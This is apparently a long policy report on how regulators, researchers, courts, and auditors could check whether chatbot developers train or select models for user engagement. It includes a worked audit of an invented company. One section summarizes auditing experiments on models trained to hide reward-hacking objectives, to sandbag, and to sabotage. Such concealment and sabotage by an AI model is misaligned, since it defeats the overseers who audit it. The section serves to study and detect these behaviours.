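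The audit rules on EUR-Lex require the independent auditor to have a high, though not absolute, level of confidence that the audit has missed no misstatements. According to the Council of the EU, the auditor checks whether a company has met its obligations under the DSA and under any codes of conduct it has joined. Neither covers OpenAI's statement that it does not optimize for time spent, so an auditor could approve the company without examining that statement. If OpenAI listed the policy in its risk assessment as a protection for users' mental health, the auditor would have a reason to check whether OpenAI follows it.

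Regulators have the strongest powers. They could ask OpenAI whether any reward signal predicts return visits, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 1 percent of its annual turnover for a misleading answer. But regulators are allowed to use what they learn only to check compliance, and they have to protect trade secrets. If the Commission investigated and found nothing wrong, the public might never learn what it had seen.

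Enforcement is also slow. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that the Commission fined the shopping platform Temu in May 2026, almost exactly two years after designating it. The Commission treats design that holds people's attention as a possible risk, and in July 2026 it issued preliminary findings on addictive design at Instagram and Facebook. Those findings concern feeds, and the Commission has not yet applied the same reasoning to a chatbot.

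### Search or conversation

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The 159.1 million monthly users that OpenAI declared are those who use its search function. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reporting by Politico, argues that the designation covers retrieval but largely leaves out conversation. The DSA should apply when someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but it may not apply if they go on to discuss whom to vote for. On this reading, the DSA would also exclude a lonely user's late-night chat, the kind of conversation that matters most for claims about engagement.

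Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, read the law more broadly. OpenAI must assess risks from its service and its "related systems", and they think the chat function could be one of these systems. They add that the designation does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. However, their comparison with Snapchat supports a narrower reading, because the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging.

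The Commission's announcement gives it powers over the functions behind the service and "where applicable, any related system", which leaves the question open. The full decision might settle it, but *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, by the legal scholar Mast (2026), says the Commission had not published the decision by September 2. Mast considers the search-engine label defensible, though lawmakers designed the DSA for services that spread other people's content and a chatbot also creates its own. MLex reported that a cross-party group in the European Parliament had asked the Commission whether search and conversation count as one service or two.

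The distinction may matter less for training, because if the same model writes the search answers and the ordinary replies, a reward for return visits would affect both. A regulator who could examine only search would still have grounds to ask how OpenAI trained the model behind it. The narrow reading would do more to keep regulators from examining features that have little to do with search, such as notifications that invite a user back to an old conversation.

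### A request for A/B test results

Suppose a university team wants to know whether OpenAI launches versions of ChatGPT that bring people back at the expense of their well-being. It asks for the results of every test in 2027 that compared candidate models on live users. For each candidate, it wants the share of users who returned within a week, the share of conversations that showed emotional reliance, and whether OpenAI launched it. These records would distinguish Alder from Birch in the earlier example.

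The law gives unusually clear support for such a request. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the procedure, names the results of A/B tests among the data that researchers can request. Access is only for research on risks to society in the EU or on measures against them, so the team could not apply just to check whether OpenAI's public statements are true. It would have to present the project as a study of mental well-being, which the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list as one of these risks.

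Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* describes the Irish regulator's part in the process. The regulator would decide on this request because OpenAI's European company is in Dublin. If it approved the project, it would send OpenAI a formal demand called a reasoned request. OpenAI would then have 15 days to ask for changes, and could do so only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information.

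| Possible objection from OpenAI | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| "We did not keep those results." | A permitted ground, but OpenAI must justify it and the regulator checks whether the data are really out of reach. |
| "They would reveal trade secrets." | A permitted ground if the danger is significant, but OpenAI must propose another way to give access. |
| "They would help our competitors." | Commercial interests alone do not justify automatic refusal, though they can justify tighter security. |
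| "The tests concern chat, not search." | Neither of the two grounds. OpenAI would probably have to challenge the whole request. |

For an objection like the last one, the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* suggests that a company may need to use the appeal routes in Irish broadcasting law, which have short deadlines.

OpenAI could address the trade-secret objection by reporting only the difference between each candidate model's return rate and the current model's. If the current model has a return rate of 60.0 percent and three candidates have rates of 61.2, 60.5 and 60.1 percent, OpenAI would report differences of 1.2, 0.5 and 0.1 percentage points. Competitors would not learn how many users return, but researchers could still see whether OpenAI kept choosing the candidate with the largest gain. The regulator could also require the researchers to work in a data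 clean room.

The regulator has 80 working days to decide on the application. A request for changes can add 30 days, and mediation, if both sides agree to it, can add another 65 working days. Together these steps can take nearly eight months, not counting public holidays, appeals or the time OpenAI gets to deliver the data. A team that applied in early January 2027 might wait until late August for a final answer.

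Even a successful request could leave gaps. The regulation mentions test results but not the memos in which managers explain a launch. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that the DSA never defines "data" and that platforms prefer to interpret the word as ready-made, aggregated datasets. The researchers might therefore learn which candidate won without learning why. OpenAI could also test candidates only on users outside the EU and argue that the results are irrelevant to risks within it. That argument would be weak if OpenAI then launched the winner in Europe.

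### What happened to requests for social media data

Researchers have been able to apply for platforms' internal data since late October 2025, but the process was slow in its first months. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their own rejected application in *If at first you don’t succeed*. Their team of two computer scientists and a lawyer wanted TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, and applied through the Dutch regulator on the day the application website opened. In February 2026 the Irish regulator, which has the final say over TikTok, told them they had failed five of the seven conditions.

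Some of the failures were avoidable. The team could not prove that its members worked at universities because it had sent documents in a language that the Irish regulator doesn't officially use. It also had not justified in enough detail the data and time periods it requested. Goanta and Iamnitchi conclude that an application is a legal procedure that needs a university's lawyers, data protection officers and security staff from the start. A team asking for OpenAI's A/B tests should expect at least as much scrutiny, since those tests are more sensitive business data.

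Other applicants had also made little progress by the spring of 2026. Regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, some of them about AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) quotes a Commission official as saying that nobody had yet obtained data, though the process was improving. PPC Land reported that in Germany, applicants had withdrawn six of the first eight applications by the end of 2025.

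The closest precedent for a request to OpenAI is AlgorithmWatch's request for internal figures on Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. The campaign group asked how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google to read the summary. The request concerns how an AI feature changes the way people use a service, and Google would have to answer it from its own logs.

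Access to public data has a longer record. The Commission fined X 120 million euros in December 2025, including 40 million for obstructing researchers, according to *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026). In July 2026 it approved X's plan to correct the failures. *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access under Article 40(12)* (2026) reports that the Commission has also preliminarily found Meta and TikTok in breach because their procedures were burdensome and their tools gave incomplete or unreliable data. Researchers with a clear right to data may still not get usable access until a platform is fined.

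Public data would reveal less about ChatGPT than about a social network, because most ChatGPT conversations are private. But the X decision may help outside testers. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that a platform cannot use its contract terms to ban researchers from scraping (automatically collecting) public data. If regulators decided that ChatGPT's replies to a researcher's own prompts were public data, the same rule could protect weekly tests of sycophancy on the real app. OpenAI could object that a reply doesn't exist until someone asks for it, and that each one uses computing power.

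### The Federal Trade Commission

On September 11, 2025, the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies monetize user engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after release. It issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

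Because the companies have to answer, their replies are better evidence than a blog post. But the question about monetizing engagement is about how use turns into money, so OpenAI could answer it fully by describing subscriptions and advertising, without revealing whether return rates influenced training or launches. Answers to the questions about testing could reveal more if a company's tests measured both harm and return visits.

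The public may wait years for the results. In December 2020, the FTC sent similar orders to nine social media and video companies, asking among other things how they measured and promoted engagement. Its staff published a report in September 2024, 45 months later. At that pace, a report on companion chatbots would appear in mid-2029. The FTC also can't publish trade secrets, so the report may describe the companies as a group without disclosing what each one rewarded.

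A second inquiry could go further. On September 30, 2026, the New York Times reported, citing a source, that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices (Deutscher, 2026, *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks*). The agency was reportedly drafting civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for documents and answers. The reported subjects include harm from AI agents but do not specifically include engagement. However, an inquiry into deception could cover any public statement that influences customers, and investigators could then request the records behind OpenAI's promise about time spent.

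The FTC normally keeps such records confidential unless it brings a case. In 2023, it sued Amazon over the process for canceling a Prime subscription, alleging that managers had slowed or rejected simpler designs because those designs would reduce revenue. Amazon settled in 2025 for $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing. An investigator would want similar evidence from OpenAI about what managers rejected and why.

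### State reporting laws

Nearly 100 bills on chatbots were before US state legislatures by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. From July 2027, it requires companies that run companion chatbots to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish data from the reports.

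These reports will contain little information about engagement. The law does not require companies to report time spent or return rates, and a company whose user base doubled would report about twice as many referrals even if its chatbot stayed the same. An earlier draft of the bill would have required companies to take steps against unpredictable rewards that encourage more use, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

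Ambrose, who works for the technology think tank ITIF, favors transparency but advises against legal time limits and treating chatbots as addictive. A legislator who agreed could still require companies to report what share of users return each week and whether they consider that figure when making launch decisions. This would give researchers the figures that OpenAI's voluntary releases omit, without imposing any restrictions.

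### What lawsuits reveal

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial through a process called discovery, which a judge can enforce. In the copyright case that the New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, more than any academic team has had access to.

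The public hasn't seen those conversations either, because of a protective order, a court order that lets a company mark documents as confidential. The other side's lawyers and experts can read these documents but can't share them. The documents usually become public only if someone uses them in a court filing or at trial, and the company can ask the judge to seal even those. Lawyers could therefore know for years whether a developer had rewarded return visits without being allowed to say so publicly.

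An OpenAI strategy memo from the end of 2024, described by Futurism, became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google. In it, OpenAI planned to turn ChatGPT into a "super-assistant" that knows its users, is available everywhere and serves as their "interface to the internet". The public version is heavily redacted, and the quoted passages include no engagement metric. It shows that OpenAI wanted people to rely on ChatGPT for many daily tasks, which would raise use, but a company could pursue that goal just by improving the product.

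The trials of social media companies have produced more direct evidence. In February 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified in Los Angeles in a case about harm to young users. The plaintiff's lawyer showed the jury emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg aimed for double-digit percentage increases in time spent. Zuckerberg replied that Meta had since abandoned such goals. The lawyer then showed a later document listing "milestones" for Instagram, in which average daily use rose from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg said the milestones helped managers check how the company was doing and were not targets.

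OpenAI's statement that it pays attention to whether users return has the same ambiguity. A written figure for future usage proves that managers were watching it, but not that anyone changed the product to reach it. To show that, the lawyer would need a document connecting the figure to a decision, such as a rejected design or an employee's bonus. The trial still went further than any outside study could, because Zuckerberg had to explain the document under oath.

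In February 2026, OpenAI announced that a California court had combined several similar cases against the company over ChatGPT and mental health into one proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. Families and users write their complaints before OpenAI has to produce its records, so any claim in them that OpenAI built ChatGPT to maximize engagement is an allegation, usually based on the user's own chats and on public statements. OpenAI fairly cautioned that initial filings often leave out much of the context, but it holds most of the missing records.

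A settlement can end a case before the records produced in discovery become public. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle a lawsuit by Megan Garcia, whose teenage son had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Families may have good reasons to settle, including privacy and the strain of a trial. But after a settlement, the records usually stay confidential, and the parties often have to return or destroy them.

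The parties to a lawsuit can agree to make internal documents public. The 1998 settlement between US states and tobacco companies required the companies to put millions of internal documents online, and researchers still use them. Meta's multi-billion-dollar settlement of August 2026, which still needed court approval, focuses on product changes, including default time limits and restrictions on late-night use for American teenagers. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) asks who will be able to independently check whether such measures work, since X and Meta have closed the tools that researchers once used. If chatbot developers reach similar settlements, their A/B test results would be worth requesting as part of the terms.

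### Share prospectuses

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first describe its business in a prospectus. Investors can sue over false statements in it or important omissions that make it misleading. In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, issued guidance that a company reporting a performance measure should generally define it, explain why it is useful to investors and say how managers use it. Social media companies have long reported their daily and monthly users this way.

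Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, so these rules now apply to its statements to investors. The most informative disclosure would be a key metric that measures how often users return or how long they spend, with an explanation of how managers use it. This would show that engagement influences how managers judge the business, but not that the metric influenced Claude's training. A warning that revenue depends on keeping users would reveal even less, since nearly every subscription business could give one.

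The absence of an engagement measure from a company's prospectus proves little about whether the company optimizes for engagement. A company reports the measures it considers important to investors, and one that earns most of its money from business customers may report revenue per customer rather than minutes of chat. Its managers could still look at how often users return before each launch. SEC staff can write to a company to ask about a measure that it uses internally but leaves out of the prospectus. The SEC later publishes these letters and the company's replies, so an outsider could search them for questions about how often users return.

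## Audits of training and launch records

Courts and regulators obtain a developer's records slowly and in pieces. An auditor with inside access could read the reward signals, A/B test results and reasons for each launch together, which is the most direct way to check a claim about engagement. In experiments with deliberately flawed models, some kinds of inside access have helped auditors much more than others.

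### Searching for a planted objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic held a blind auditing game. They trained a language model to have, and to conceal, an objective based on reward hacking, which means earning high scores from a reward signal in ways its designers did not intend. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the teams found it.

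People can't play such a game twice, because they know the answer after the first time, so Anthropic built an AI agent to play it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes the agent, which could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. In one run, the internal activity led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often. The agent then asked for travel advice about Switzerland, and the model told it to pack bottled water.

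A single agent found the hidden objective in 13 percent of attempts. It tended to stick with an early guess, so Anthropic pooled the findings of many agents, which raised the success rate to 42 percent. Anthropic had developed the agent on this same game, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar one. Searching the training data and interpreting the model's internal activity were key to winning, and an outsider with an ordinary account can do neither.

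Access to a model's internals is not always so useful. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues' collection of models with hidden behaviors, tools for examining internals made little difference when models had learned the behavior from example conversations. When models had also received the stronger of two kinds of concealment training, these tools slightly lowered the audits' success rate. In another blind game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), even auditors with access to internals could not reliably tell which models were hiding their abilities.

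A later Anthropic exercise shows the danger of relying on averages. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an audit could distinguish three models trained to sabotage the company's work from two harmless ones. A researcher working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor alone flagged only one saboteur. It had recorded incriminating conversations with the other two, but summaries of about 2,100 conversations obscured them. The test was fairly easy because the saboteurs had not learned to hide.

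An auditor investigating engagement has an advantage over these teams, because the developer's own files should show its aims. If the developer never trained for engagement but chose which versions to launch by how often users came back, those files may be the only evidence.

### Proposals for audits

Georgetown Law (2025) published a list of measures against sycophancy, including several that an engagement auditor would want. It asks companies to have independent auditors examine their models, to document who authorized each release and to check training data for explicit or implicit rewards for flattery. Records of who authorized each release would fill a gap, because Aaronson and Moreno (2026) found in *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* that none of four developers, including OpenAI and Google, named on its website who was accountable for responsible AI.

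The list also calls for controlled experiments on memory and for research on session length. A company could randomly assign users a chatbot with a long or short memory, then compare how often each version flatters them. It can't make people chat for longer, but it could cut off saved conversations at different points and have the model write the next reply. These experiments would show the effects of memory and long sessions but not why the company built the product that way, so Georgetown Law also asks whether companies designed memory to increase engagement and subscription revenue or to improve safety and accuracy. An auditor would look for the answer in planning documents.

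State officials soon made similar demands. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Chai, asking for audits that regulators could review and for decisions about model safety to be kept separate from revenue goals (Attorneys General, 2025; Connecticut Attorney General, 2025).

The most detailed proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), defines four levels of assurance, meaning how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. It describes its cost estimates as very uncertain, and its dates for the two highest levels assume large investments.

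| Level | What the auditor can use | Estimated cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | The model through an API, company statements and a few interviews, usually over some weeks | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
| 2, moderate | Samples of training logs and data, decision records and interviews across teams, over months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Any system, process or decision, over several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
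| 4, very high | Continuous checks designed to catch deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

A Level 1 audit would add little to what outsiders already know about engagement, because the auditor largely trusts the company's account of its training. At Level 2, an auditor could establish whether the company followed its stated criteria for a particular launch. Confirming that no measure of engagement influenced any model would require at least a Level 3 audit.

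Brundage and colleagues include addiction to AI and emotional dependence among the risks that audits should cover. They note that two US state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, leave this category out.

No outside audit appears to have examined whether a developer trained or selected a chatbot for engagement. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, assessments using non-public information mostly concerned biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and deception by models. They count a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first Level 1 audits.

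Outside access has since grown. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate model alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported in December that AI companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Auditors hired to monitor safety might never ask about return rates unless their contracts require it.

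### An audit of one invented update

Suppose a firm called Cedar says it uses no measure of engagement in training or launch decisions. It releases an update to its chatbot in May, and an auditor spends three months checking whether the claim was true of that update.

The auditor begins with the configuration files for the training run, which list every reward signal and its weight.

| Name in Cedar's files | Weight | Source of the score |
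|---|---|---|
| Answer quality | 0.50 | Paid raters' choices between replies |
| Safety | 0.25 | Automatic checks for harmful content |
| Candor | 0.15 | A model that penalizes flattery |
| Conversation flow | 0.10 | A model that predicts users' thumbs-up ratings |

None of these signals measures use, but the last one includes users' approval. To test whether an invitation to continue raises a reply's score on that signal, the auditor adds one to a copy of each of 10,000 saved replies and scores both versions. If invitations had no effect, the version with the invitation would score higher about half the time. It scores higher 71 percent of the time, so Cedar has been optimizing for engagement indirectly, perhaps without noticing.

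User data can also enter training through the example conversations that a model learns to imitate. Cedar took its examples from real conversations and kept only those with at least ten user messages. An engineer explains that this was a quick way to remove trivial exchanges. The reason may be innocent, but the filter selects for conversation length, which is a measure of use. Cedar's claim about training is therefore false, but an auditor who read only the list of rewards would have missed this.

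Next come the launch records. Cedar's policy is to release the candidate with the highest "quality score" among those that pass its safety tests. An internal document defines the score as

L = 0.5T + 0.2S + 0.3V

where T is the change in tasks completed, S the change in users' satisfaction and V the change in "lasting value", all in percentage points compared with the current model. The database query behind V shows that "lasting value" is the share of users who return within seven days. The auditor recalculates every candidate's score without it.

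| Candidate | T | S | V | Cedar's score | Score without V | Safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4.0 | +1.0 | +0.2 | 2.26 | 2.20 | Passed |
| B (released) | +2.5 | +2.0 | +2.5 | 2.40 | 1.65 | Passed |
| C | +1.0 | +0.5 | +1.0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | Passed |
| D | +3.0 | +2.5 | +3.5 | 3.05 | 2.00 | Failed |

Cedar followed its written policy. It even rejected D, which had the highest score, because D failed the safety tests. But without the return rate, A would have won. B beats A only if V has a weight above about 0.24. At a weight of 0.2, Cedar's claim about launches would still have been false, but the return rate would not have changed which version users got.

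Every candidate in the table had a higher return rate than the current model, so an alarm for falling returns would not have stopped any of them. This contradicts one reply Cedar might make, that it tracks returns only to catch faults.

The auditor then separately interviews the people who approved the launch. Two say they chose the highest-scoring version that passed. A third recalls a tester warning that B kept trying to prolong conversations. If a manager said that Cedar rejected A because it cost too much to run, the auditor would look for a cost estimate written before the decision.

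Recalculating one launch may miss the effects of earlier ones. All four candidates descended from earlier versions, and if Cedar also chose those by return rate, even A may have inherited some of their tendencies. The auditor should repeat the calculation for earlier launches. Testing the effect of a reward signal is more expensive, because someone has to retrain the model without it, though retraining a smaller model might give a rough answer.

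Without revealing any weights, the public report could state that one reward signal favored invitations to continue, that Cedar selected training examples by length, and that Cedar based its May launch decision on the return rate. Readers would learn much more from these findings than from a pass-or-fail certificate.

### Missing records, new names and proxies

Cedar's auditor saw every relevant file for one update, but an auditor checking years of work would probably have to sample the records. Suppose a company has records of 200 training runs, and five of those runs used an engagement signal. A random sample of 40 runs would miss all five about 32 percent of the time. If only one run used the signal, the sample would miss it 80 percent of the time.

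The company might also leave runs out of its records. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing the computing power a company used with what its listed runs would need. This could expose a large hidden training run, but not a hidden launch criterion, which uses almost no computing power. They also recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds material without good reason, as financial auditors do. If Cedar could not produce the results for its rejected candidates, the auditor should report that the claim about launches remains unconfirmed, not that the audit found no problem.

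New names are easier to deal with, because an auditor can read the code that calculates each measure. A proxy, a different measure that rises and falls with use, is harder. Suppose Cedar replaced the return rate with a "delight score" from a model that had learned what returning users tend to like. The auditor could check past candidates to see whether the score follows return rates even among versions that are equally useful. The partial correlation measures this:

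r(M,R | T) = (r(M,R) − r(M,T) × r(R,T)) / √((1 − r(M,T)²)(1 − r(R,T)²))

where M is the suspected proxy, R the return rate, T the share of tasks completed, and r the correlation between two measures. Suppose return rates and completed tasks have a correlation of 0.5. If the delight score has a correlation of 0.8 with returns and 0.5 with tasks, the partial correlation is 0.73, so the score follows returns for reasons other than completed tasks. If the correlations are 0.4 with returns and 0.8 with tasks, the result is zero, and usefulness explains the whole connection. The auditor would need dozens of candidates for a reliable estimate. A strong partial correlation also doesn't prove intent, since people may return for benefits that a count of tasks misses.

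### Who pays and who publishes

An auditor who depends on a company for the next contract has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want to ban fees that depend on the result, require a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers, and bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit. They point out that other fields treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees. That limit would be hard to meet in AI, where there are few large developers to audit.

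Even a non-profit can depend on the company it investigates. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that METR's inquiry into a security incident involving OpenAI used $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI had paid for. The payment doesn't show that METR was lenient with OpenAI, and METR might not have been able to afford the work otherwise, but an investigator with its own budget would not have to ask the company for funding.

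Brundage and colleagues list alternatives such as payment by insurers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry, but do not recommend one because there is little evidence about which works best. The best-known evidence comes from pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the payment method alone mattered, but a regulator could adopt all the changes together for chatbot audits.

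Control over publication can affect an audit's independence as much as money does. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* relays an October 2026 Reuters report that both companies had tried to control what independent auditors published. Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information. A company can fairly remove a reward weight from a report, but not the finding that the reward favored longer conversations. The attorneys general asked companies to let outside evaluators publish without company approval.

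### Trade secrets and constant updates

Companies already show secrets to some outsiders. A firm considering a takeover, for example, may have a separate team study the other company's confidential files in a data clean room. Brundage and colleagues propose similar arrangements for AI, including having auditors work on the developer's premises and dividing sensitive material among them so that few people see all of it. The developer's board, and sometimes a regulator, would receive the full report, while the public would get a version without the secrets. Auditors who leaked anything could face legal and professional penalties.

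Constant updates are a more serious difficulty. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reported in September 2026 that AI systems were evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. An audit of Cedar's May update would provide little evidence about a model Cedar trained with a new reward and released in July.

Auditors could check the rules for making updates as well as the updates themselves. These rules include reward weights, data filters and launch formulas, which probably change less often than the models. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding should state the conditions it depends on and lapse when they change. Software could alert Cedar's auditor whenever someone edited the launch formula, and the auditor would review the edit within days. Between alerts, the auditor could check randomly selected launches without telling Cedar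 in advance which ones.

### Tamper-evident logs and whistleblowers

All of these checks depend on records that the company could alter before the auditor arrives. A cryptographic commitment makes such changes detectable. If the company publishes a file's hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, on the day it creates the file, an auditor can later check that the file hasn't changed.

The company can also link its records in a chain:

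hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ, secretₙ)

where H is the program that produces the hash, and hₙ₋₁ is the hash of the previous entry. Changing or deleting an old record changes every later hash, so the chain would no longer match the published values. The secret is a random number that only the company and its auditor see. Without it, a competitor who knew the format of a record could guess a reward weight by trying every likely value until the hash matched.

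Before its May test, Cedar could have committed to a list of the four candidates, the measures it would compare and the launch formula, then added the results to the chain when they arrived. If it had later dropped candidate A from the records or given V a smaller weight, the auditor would have noticed. Brundage and colleagues reserve the most elaborate versions of such logging for Level 4, but developers could start keeping dated hashes of ordinary files now with little effort.

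A hash proves that a record has not changed, but the record may have been false when it was written. Managers could agree on a launch in an unrecorded conversation and then write down a more flattering reason than the real one. The auditor can catch some omissions by comparing the log with other evidence, such as by checking that every model on Cedar's servers has an entry. To find the rest, the auditor needs to hear from people who were there. The public learned of the Model Behavior team's objections to the GPT-4o candidate HH from employees, not from OpenAI's own account.

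Georgetown Law recommends that companies tell employees and contractors how to report safety concerns to regulators without retaliation. Brundage and colleagues also suggest rewards for people who reveal what a company has hidden from its auditors. Suppose ten people know that "lasting value" means return rate, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 40 percent, and it would be 80 percent if legal protection raised each person's chance to 15 percent.

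Employees can misunderstand a decision or hold a grudge, so the auditor has to check what they say. Committed logs make this easier. If someone at Cedar said that managers had changed the launch formula after seeing the results, the auditor could compare the date of the log entry for the change with the date of the entry for the results.
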